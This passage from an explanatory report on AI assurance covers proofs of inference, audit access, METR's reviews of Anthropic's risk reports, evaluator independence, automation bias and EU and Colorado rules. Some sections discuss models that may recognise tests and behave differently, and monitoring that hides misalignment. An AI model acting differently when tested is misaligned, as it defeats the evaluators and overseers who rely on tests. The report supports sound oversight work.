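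These proofs still take a lot of time and memory. Sanjaya and colleagues tested an existing system, zkGPT, on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On a machine with 192 processor cores, producing 64 tokens (words or parts of words) took 0.095 seconds, but proving the result took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. For 256 tokens, the proof needed 532 gigabytes of memory. Their own method splits the proof into parts that computers can work on at the same time, which makes it up to 6.84 times faster, but a proof would still take more than 200 times as long as the answer.

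*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, another system that proves the whole calculation, takes 388 seconds to prove a result from Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion weights, and 2.36 seconds to check the proof. The paper's own method takes only milliseconds for both, but it proves only the values along a path through the network, and the proof reveals the weights on that path. The proof is also larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

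The same techniques can prove that a model passed a test. *FunnelAudit* notes that a company can prove it ran an agreed audit on committed data and a committed model without revealing either. The invented lender could, for example, prove that version 3.2 was right on at least 850 of an auditor's 1,000 test loans. It would have to commit to the model before seeing those loans, because otherwise it could train a model to pass. The lender's model is tiny compared with GPT-2, so the computation needed for the proof should be much less of an obstacle.

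For the March refusal, a proof would have confirmed that version 3.2 gives 0.66 for an income of 27,000, but it would not have revealed the missing job.

### Do the logs answer the question?

Organisations can also assume their records are the right ones simply because they have them. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests this for AI agents with 64 synthetic cases that combine eight kinds of record with eight conditions. In one condition the records are complete. In the others, the approval, the policy or the model version is missing, the records disagree about who acted, links between records are broken, or only the final action or later paperwork survives.

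Each case raises eight questions:

- Who acted?
- On whose authority?
- What did they do, and what were they allowed to do?
- Which policy applied?
- What was the decision based on?
- Which data and tools did they use?
- Which versions of the model and instructions were running?
- How well can anyone verify the answers?

The records count as sufficient only if they contain the answer to every question that matters to the case, as they do in the eight complete cases. Solozobov compared several rules for judging whether records are sufficient.

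| The records are sufficient if... | Cases judged sufficient | Wrongly judged sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| a record of the agent's steps exists | 56 | 48 (75%) |
| a record in a valid format exists | 56 | 48 (75%) |
| a ledger or signed record exists | 40 | 32 (50%) |
| all four documents on a checklist exist | 8 | 0 |
| they pass a validator made for that kind of record | 8 | 0 |
| Solozobov's scorer finds an answer to each question | 8 | 0 |

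The first three rules fail badly because they don't take a record's contents into account. The hypothetical lender would make the same mistake if it assumed that a log containing a score could also show which threshold applied.

The rest of the table is harder to interpret. The checklist and the validator did as well as Solozobov's more detailed scorer, which was right on only 56% of the individual questions. On who acted, the scorer was right in 75% of cases, but always answering "the records are clear" would give the same result. The checklist counts documents, which should not reveal whether they disagree, yet it rejected the cases in which the records merely disagreed about who acted. The checklist's perfect result therefore probably comes from how the cases were built.

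Within each condition, each of the first three rules also gave the same result for all eight kinds of record, so the 64 cases provide little more evidence than eight would. Solozobov wrote the rules that generate both the cases and the correct answers, and acknowledges that the cases can't show how often real records have these gaps.

### Does documentation become paperwork?

Critics object that staff fill in forms because they have to, and nobody uses the result. Some research supports this. Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists burden evaluators and make teams duplicate each other's work, and that developers have not widely adopted this kind of documentation. Half of the benchmarks they examined had documentation that was at most 10.7% complete by their standard. Wan and colleagues found that many companies publish a model card or technical report that omits essential facts, such as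 the model's size.

A declaration can also be impossible to check. Azarang selected 15 public software projects because they used tools that attach a signed statement of origin to each release. Seven of them published only source code, with no finished files to compare with such a statement. Azarang could measure seven projects, and five of those had done everything they declared. The sample is small, but it suggests that projects often do what they declare.

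Outside pressure can also lead companies to disclose new information. After companies saw their draft scores in the transparency index and responded, the scores rose by almost ten points on average, though part of the increase came from corrections and clarifications. This pressure depends on companies' cooperation, which is declining. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, reports on its website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% the year before.

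None of these studies measured whether better documentation leads to better decisions. The objection is also weaker for logs that software creates as it runs than for documents that people write, because logs take little staff time and are harder to fill with vague phrases.

The invented lender could test how useful its records are by choosing 100 past refusals at random and asking someone who had no part in them to reconstruct each one. That person would rerun the archived model on the stored input, compare the score with the logged one, and ask the people named in the record for their reasons. If all 100 attempts succeeded, the lender could be 95% confident that it could reconstruct at least 97% of its refusals. To test whether it can also correct refusals, it would have to follow some successful appeals until the applicant received the loan.

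## Independent review and audit

The hypothetical lender's developers chose the test loans, the fairness measure and the records to keep. NTIA notes that organisations may judge their own work more leniently than outsiders would.

A second reader can also catch ordinary mistakes. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

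### Effective challenge in banks

American bank supervisors call this kind of review "effective challenge". *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other agencies as letter SR 26-2, describes it as critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risk and get appropriate changes made. Reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to force changes.

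Suppose the invented lender asks a statistician from another department to review the loan model. The statistician finds that the test loans include almost no part-time workers and recommends delaying the launch. If the credit-risk manager can ignore the recommendation, the lender has had a competent and independent review but no effective challenge. A reviewer with a veto wouldn't provide effective challenge either if their bonus depended on the launch date, or if they didn't know enough statistics to spot the problem.

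The guidance divides validation into three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness** concerns the model's design, assumptions and data, including the developers' reasons for their main choices.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what happened. If the scores implied 20 defaults among 400 approved loans and there were 36, chance would be an unlikely explanation, provided the defaults were independent.
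- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs a model before it has been validated, it should limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. The amount of work should match what is at stake, so a model that decides thousands of loans needs more scrutiny than one that forecasts demand for stationery. The agencies consider the rigour of the review more important than the reviewers' position in the organisation, but they warn about conflicting incentives between the people who build models and those who validate them. Internal auditors check that this process works but do not repeat the validation.

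A bank that buys a model may not receive its code, data or method, but the same principles still apply. The bank should learn what it can about the model's design and development data, and compare the model's outputs with real outcomes.

SR 26-2 replaced 2011 guidance and creates no enforceable standard. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the national bank regulator's version, also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

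The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. If the invented lender were a large American bank, the guidance would cover its loan model but not the language model that reads its appeals letters, even though the language model is much harder to check. The agencies plan to ask banks for information about their use of generative and agentic AI.

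### What auditors can learn from different kinds of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors needed to examine a model's internals as well as its outputs, along with information about how the company had built and used it. At the time, most outside auditors could only send inputs to a model and study its outputs.

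| Access | What an auditor could establish about the invented appeals model | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often it errs on the auditor's letters; whether changing a name changes its recommendation | Whether it fails on letters nobody tried; whether customers get the same version |
| Internals | Whether a deliberate search finds worse failures; which internal signals affect a recommendation | Whether the data behind the model were fair; whether staff follow its advice blindly |
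| Data and documents | Whether test letters were also in the training data; whether the developers left out bad results | Whether the documents are complete and true |

Output tests can provide strong evidence about common behaviour, but they can miss rare failures. A system that produces 3,000 test letters without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million requests a day. An auditor with access to the system's internals can calculate which changes to an input affect the output most, instead of trying changes at random. They can also retrain a copy to check for abilities that the system does not normally show.

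A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 lists among the limitations of its analysis that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. An auditor who sees only a model's outputs has little means of finding out whether it recognised a test.

An auditor can't substitute one kind of access for another, because documents can contain information that a system's outputs and weights don't. For example, if the developers tried 20 fairness measures and reported only the one that looked best, their internal test results might reveal this, but the outputs and weights would not.

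### AI Assurance Levels

Access had not improved much by January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments of the most capable models still relied on public information and products. Where companies gave more access, they usually did so under private contracts and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company:

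- **AAL-1** is an audit of a particular system over a limited period. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company. This is the best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for all developers of the most capable models.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and takes a wider view of risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
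- **AAL-3** takes still less on trust and covers the full range of relevant systems, risks and internal processes. It is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** adds continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

Suppose a company claims that its staff investigate every serious safety alert. An AAL-1 auditor might test the alert system and accept the company's account of what happens next. An AAL-2 auditor could also read the investigation records and interview staff. But those records would look fine if the company had already deleted the embarrassing alerts. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would need a way to detect both the deletion and whether the company had supplied a different model for the audit. Cryptographic proofs could help detect a substituted model, but they are still too slow for large models.

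The levels measure confidence in the findings, not the safety of the company, so a company could get an AAL-2 report that its safeguards are poor. Even a report at a high level can become outdated, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with a list of the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, a finding about a model's refusals might lapse when the company retrains the model, while one about the company's board could remain valid until the next periodic review.

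Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that would gain business or influence from more auditing, including METR and the AI Underwriting Company. This is a reason to examine the proposal's details carefully, but it does not weaken the distinction between checking a statement and accepting it.

### A prototype tried on two systems

Kim and colleagues have built and tried a complete assurance process for more ordinary systems. It has four parts: a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each of those people, a rubric that compares the system and its development with good practice, and a template for the final report. The interviews are with leaders, developers, users and the people the system affects.

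The researchers applied the process to a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and another that allocates housing assistance at a public agency. They also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the process is sound and comprehensive, works in different kinds of organisation and finds problems specific to a system. The trials also showed that assessors need to adapt the process to each case and time the assessment carefully.

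This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The researchers applied their own process, so it is not yet clear whether other assessors would get the same results. The six experts could judge whether the process looked usable and effective, but their opinions don't show how many faults it misses. A stronger test would be to plant known faults in several systems and give those systems to two groups of assessors, one using the process and the other using their normal methods. Kim and colleagues also do not try to show that a better development process causes better outcomes, which they say would take long studies across many fields.

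Their definition of "third party" is also looser than many readers would expect. It includes anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a lender's own validation department could qualify even though the lender also employs the developers.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The August risk report is one of the most detailed safety arguments that an outsider has reviewed. In it, Anthropic presents its case on misalignment, the danger that models will pursue harmful aims of their own, as numbered claims. Three of the claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe, undetected misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from other forms of misalignment.

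In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

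METR's agreement that the risk is low is much less reassuring than it sounds, because it depends mainly on the model's limited capabilities. A more capable model could remove that reason for agreeing, even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same.

The review also shows the value of non-public documents. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they worked only from the internal version and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes in response to its comments and kept all their conclusions.

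METR got much more access for a second assessment, which looked at how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It published the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

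The extra access did not extend to readers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made cuts, and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. Because outsiders cannot see this evidence, much of which had more than one plausible interpretation, they have to trust METR's judgement on the points they would most want to check.

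### Is METR independent enough?

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It said evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

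Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and a bank supervisor because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them.

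METR's published criticism is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews, so they don't show what would happen if it found an unacceptable risk. Of the bank supervisors' three conditions, METR is strongest on expertise. Its independence is open to dispute, and its standing rests mainly on its ability to embarrass Anthropic in public.

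The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. The signatories also want each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in the forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1. Its employment check does not cover recent jobs at an AI company, past consulting or pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose if a competitor owns part of their organisation, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. The standard also cannot stop evaluators from softening a report in the hope of getting access again, a pressure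 that affects even those who take no money from the company.

### Who pays, to what standard, and with what staff

Most companies choose their own assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objects mainly to this and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press adds that many assessors are small and can easily come to depend on the companies whose products they evaluate.

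A company can benefit from this choice even if every assessor is honest. Suppose each assessor has a 20% chance of mistakenly passing a bad model. If the company hires three whose mistakes are independent, it has a 49% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8³), and it can publish only that report. Readers would have no reason to suspect that two others existed. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Requiring companies to disclose every assessor they hired would also help, because readers could then see if a report was missing.

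The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market. Together they contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, an average of under £2 million each. Independent assessors make up a relatively small part of this market. The government thought the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI came down, but this forecast comes from a minister promoting the industry.

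ICAEW lists the main difficulties that the government found: uncertain quality, a lack of skilled people, poor access to information and the speed at which AI changes. The law firm Burges Salmon explains that it is unclear which standards assessors should meet, and that the UK's national accreditation body had not accredited the existing certifications for AI assurance. Assessors also need to know about machine learning, law, ethics, data governance and technical standards, and few people know all five. A team can cover them, but small firms may struggle to hire one.

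Without agreed standards, even a thorough audit can examine the wrong things. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important risks and the harms that affect people most, and could even protect AI companies more than the public. One of its examples is New York's law on hiring tools, which appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

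More money and staff would not solve all of this, because an independent assessor with a poor test will still get a poor result. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* points out that researchers still find it very hard to build tests that measure what they intend to, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

### What certification to ISO/IEC 42001 covers

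Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, within a stated scope, rather than how well a model performs. The organisation has to assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and correct the problems it finds.

Suppose the invented lender's policy is to measure the gap between men and women every month and investigate any gap above 20 percentage points. A certifier could confirm that the lender follows this policy. But the standard sets no maximum gap or error rate, so the certificate would not show that 20 points is acceptable, or that version 3.2 of the model is accurate. The lender could also retrain the model the day after certification and keep its certificate.

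Kim and colleagues class the standard as mainly a tool for organisations to govern their own AI. They focus on outside assessment because they think it does more to establish trust. A certificate is still useful to a buyer, since a supplier with no process for handling complaints is unlikely to fix a fault quickly. The buyer should check that the certificate's scope includes the product, and ask separately for test results on the version it will use.

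The certification from the American accountants' body and the AI Underwriting Company comes closer to assessing the product itself, because it combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

### The auditors due by the end of 2026

On 29 September 2026, AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

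The accord requires outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether a company's safeguards work, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the company's response. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet this requirement with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

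A company could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, limit the audit to the ones that work best, and publish a favourable report. Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial ties before work begins, and state clearly in their reports what they left out.

According to Reuters, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor who starts work in January may therefore have to judge a company's controls against criteria that the company has helped to choose.

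## Why assurance of the model is held to be necessary, and the objections

A lender that pays for tests, records and auditors could spend the same money on more loan officers to hear appeals. One reason to examine the AI system itself is that it repeats a mistake in every similar case, whereas a tired loan officer may misread only one file. When the invented lender's software dropped an applicant's second income, it presumably did the same for every applicant with two jobs.

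Repeated mistakes are also harder for applicants to escape. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the people who would repay. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 in 1,000 of these people gets refused by all three. If the lenders all rent the same model and give it the same data, they refuse the same 100 in 1,000, and applying elsewhere doesn't help. (Loan officers' mistakes aren't fully independent either, because officers may share training and prejudices.)

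Repetition also makes testing more worthwhile. Testing one version of a model provides evidence about every similar decision that version will make, and one correction can fix them all, whereas testing one loan officer reveals little about the next.

### Do people catch the model's mistakes?

Having a person review each decision may not catch the model's mistakes, because people tend to accept an automated answer even when other information contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of this effect in medicine. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, and showed them a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

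| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists probably did better in the left column than they would have alone, because the suggestions there were correct. Part of each drop is therefore the loss of that help rather than harm from wrong suggestions. The suggestions were also simulated, and users might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

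Still, the figures show how much a reviewed decision can depend on the quality of the advice. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the inexperienced radiologists would be right about 62% of the time. If 10% were wrong and the radiologists responded to the advice in the same way, they would be right about 74% of the time. For very experienced radiologists, the same improvement would raise accuracy from 71% to 79%. The gain could be smaller in practice if people check a more accurate system less carefully.

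The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. A lender that makes officers write a page of reasons for overruling the model, but nothing for agreeing with it, should therefore expect them to overrule it less often.

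Automation bias is stronger in some settings than in others. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by working fast. The four studies that did not find automation bias all tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work, and the few that did find it in such conditions had much weaker evidence. Dratsch and colleagues' result is an exception to this pattern, so expertise does not reliably protect against automation bias.

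*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants identified something themselves before seeing the AI's advice. They switched from their own answer to a wrong one from the AI in 3.9% of cases in one sample and 9.0% in the other. These figures are not comparable with those for reading mammograms because the tasks were so different, but committing to an answer first may have helped people resist wrong advice. The invented lender could test this by having officers record their own view of an appeal before they see the score. The study did not measure how often people overlooked a problem because the AI had failed to raise it.

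The most relevant experiment for a lender involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had them make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the two equally often, in about 55% of cases. They did not filter out the discrimination, so the fairness of the advice affected the fairness of the decisions. However, the fair AI reduced gender bias without removing the influence of the professionals' own prejudices, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's in-house research group.

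### Quality that buyers cannot see

A buyer usually can't tell a good model from a bad one by looking at it. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to show how this can drive good products off the market. Suppose a good loan model is worth 100,000 a year to a lender and a bad one 40,000, and half the models on sale are good. A lender that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, 70,000. If a good model costs 80,000 a year to supply, its maker will stop selling it, and only bad ones will remain.

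A large buyer can run its own tests, as the University of Michigan did when it found that Epic's sepsis model performed worse than Epic had reported. But many hospitals were already using the model by then, and a small hospital may never see enough sepsis cases to estimate the model's performance precisely. If an outside test is trustworthy, buyers don't have to repeat it.

### A claim about the whole needs numbers for the parts

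The invented model wrongly refused 80 of the 1,000 people in its original test. Suppose half of them appeal, and loan officers correct 60% of the refusals that are appealed. Then 40 people would appeal and 24 would get their loan, leaving 56 wrongly refused.

To claim that at most 30 people in 1,000 will remain wrongly refused, the lender would need more than better officers. Even if officers got every appeal right, the 40 people who never appealed would still have no loan. With the present appeals process, the model could make no more than 42 wrong refusals. The lender can work this out only if it knows the model's error rate.

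The lender could instead measure the final outcome and ignore the parts. That works for common errors, but it doesn't show which part to fix, and the lender has to start measuring again whenever a part changes. If a failure is rare and serious, the lender may have no outcome to measure until an accident happens.

### How far people agree on the aim

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, compared 84 documents from governments, companies and other organisations.

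| Principle | Documents that include it |
|---|---|
| Transparency, including explainability | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility, including accountability | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents surveyed. The documents also differed substantially on what each principle meant, why it mattered and how to put it into practice. For example, an organisation can support "fairness" without choosing between equal approval rates and equal error rates. The survey included few documents from Africa or South and Central America, so it does not show worldwide agreement.

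The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including being explainable, being accountable and managing harmful bias. It treats being "valid and reliable" as the foundation for the others. The framework advises organisations to measure these characteristics where they will use the system, but it sets no pass marks, and following it is voluntary.

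Much of the agreement is about voluntary measures like these. Even the American bank supervisors' guidance on models, SR 26-2, creates no enforceable standard. Wide support for testing models is therefore weak evidence that people would support a law requiring it.

### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act is the most extensive attempt to turn these aims into law. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness, will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. Their systems will also need an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act specifies no maximum error rate, so a lender will need another basis for judging whether an error rate of 12% is appropriate.

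Technical standards are supposed to fill this gap. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for ten areas, including accuracy, robustness, datasets, logging and human oversight. Once the Commission has listed a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity". This shifts the burden of proof from the provider to the authorities, who have to show that the system breaks the law.

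The bodies writing the standards missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. The EU gave this delay as one reason for postponing the duties for high-risk AI. Those for uses such as credit scoring, hiring and education now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

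CEN and CENELEC had published the first of the standards, EN 18286, by July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. The standard covers a provider's quality management system. The Commission had asked for a new standard because the aims and definitions of the existing one, ISO/IEC 42001, do not match the Act's. On 19 October, the Commission announced that it had listed EN 18286 in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

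The July data sheet lists the standards on bias, logging, risk management, datasets and cybersecurity as drafts. According to the European Parliament's briefing, every standard except EN 18286 was still in development in October. A lender can therefore get a presumption of conformity for how it manages quality, but not yet for how accurate or robust its model is.

On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to improve transparency in how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The public has a strong interest in this because these standards will determine much of what "appropriate" accuracy means in practice.

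### Colorado's repeal

In 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. Levi and Ghaemmaghami, in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, explain that the law would have given companies a duty of care to reduce the risk of algorithmic discrimination, and required yearly impact assessments and a risk management programme. Companies objected that it was unworkable and would burden small firms most. In April 2026, xAI sued to block the law, and the federal government moved to join the case. On 14 May, before the law had taken effect, the governor signed a replacement that drops all three requirements.

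The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A company must tell people that it uses an automated system in important decisions such as lending. Within 30 days of a refusal, it must describe in plain language what part the system played and explain how to get more information, such as the system's version and the sources of the personal data. The person can ask for corrections to inaccurate data and for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

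With these rights, the invented applicant with two jobs could find and correct the missing income. But a woman could not use them to discover that the model wrongly refuses more women than men, because her own file can't show a gap between groups. Under the 2024 law, the company would have had to look for such a gap itself.

The new law also relies heavily on reviewers. Its definition of meaningful review requires a trained person who has the power to change the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The legislature evidently knew about automation bias, but a definition cannot prevent it. To know whether reviewers meet the standard, the state would have to compare how often they overturn correct and incorrect decisions.

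Colorado's repeal removed the duty to check for discrimination in advance, but it did not make discrimination by AI legal. Levi and Ghaemmaghami write that the new law avoids mentioning discrimination, but one of its sections confirms that developers and companies using their systems can be liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws. The law also requires courts to divide liability by relative fault, and it voids contract terms that shift liability for a company's own discriminatory acts to the other party.

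California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's but are narrower in one respect. They apply only if the system substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A lender falls outside them if a reviewer understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's rules apply if the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. The evidence on automation bias supports Colorado's approach here, since a model can strongly influence a decision that a qualified person makes.

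In late October, the details of Colorado's law were still in dispute. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The privacy campaign group EPIC and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

Part of this conflict is about cost and who should pay it, which people can dispute while sharing the same aim, but part is about the aim itself. The Trump administration argues that state laws on algorithmic discrimination force developers to take race and sex into account improperly, and xAI's suit claimed that Colorado's law violated the constitutional right to equal protection, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). People who agree that a model should be fair can still disagree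 about whether a gap between groups is unfair. Reliability is less divisive, because few people defend a model that is wrong more often than its owner claims.

### Should engineers treat the model as untrusted?

Some safety engineers think this focus on the model is misplaced. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, contrast "safe AI" with "safe use of AI". They argue that trying to make the AI itself trustworthy is intrinsically difficult and "typically provides little credible assurance".

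Engineers assure other critical systems by combining test results with a thorough understanding of the design and its possible failures. Nobody understands a large neural network this well, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the rest of the system should treat it as an untrusted black box and check its outputs from outside. They advise regulators to focus on the deployed system and its use, and to require protections such as outside monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms. The EU's approach partly fits this advice, because most of its high-risk categories are uses of AI, such as credit scoring.

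Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use automatic emergency braking as an example in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*. A radar and a simple control program can stop a car before a collision, whatever the driving AI has decided. Engineers can assure the brake thoroughly for a narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But it may brake unnecessarily, and a sudden stop can cause a rear-end crash. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding a second AI between the driving AI and the brake, so that the car changes lanes early to avoid a possible obstacle and the brake is rarely needed.

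Checking a model's outputs instead of assuring the model itself works best when an answer is much easier to check than to find. If a language model writes a program, other software can sometimes prove that the program meets its specification, or return a counterexample if it doesn't. The model can then be wrong nine times out of ten without any faulty program passing the check, as long as the specification and the checking software are right.

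Nothing similar exists for the loan model, because no checker can determine in advance who will repay. The lender could add simple limits, such as refusing any loan whose repayments exceed 40% of the applicant's income, and run each application through the model twice, changing only the applicant's sex. These checks would catch some errors but miss most of the 80 wrong refusals.

Bloomfield and Rushby call work such as raising benchmark performance and reducing false answers "welcome and necessary", but insufficient for a dependable system. In their 2024 paper, they say that both perspectives have merit and may be worth combining. The disagreement is therefore about how much to rely on the model's own test results. These can supply most of the evidence for a claim that at most 15% of loan decisions will be wrong, but not for a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours.

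### How much does an outside checker add?

Suppose a model fails once in 100 cases, and a checker misses one failure in 100. If the two are independent, a failure gets through in only 1 in 10,000 cases (0.01 × 0.01), so together they seem excellent even though neither is very good alone.

Now suppose that a tenth of the model's failures also defeat the checker, for instance because both learned from the same faulty records. The checker still misses one in 100 of the rest. The rate becomes

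0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.00109

or about 1 in 900, which is 11 times as many failures.

| Share of the model's failures that always defeat the checker | Failures that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 900 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |

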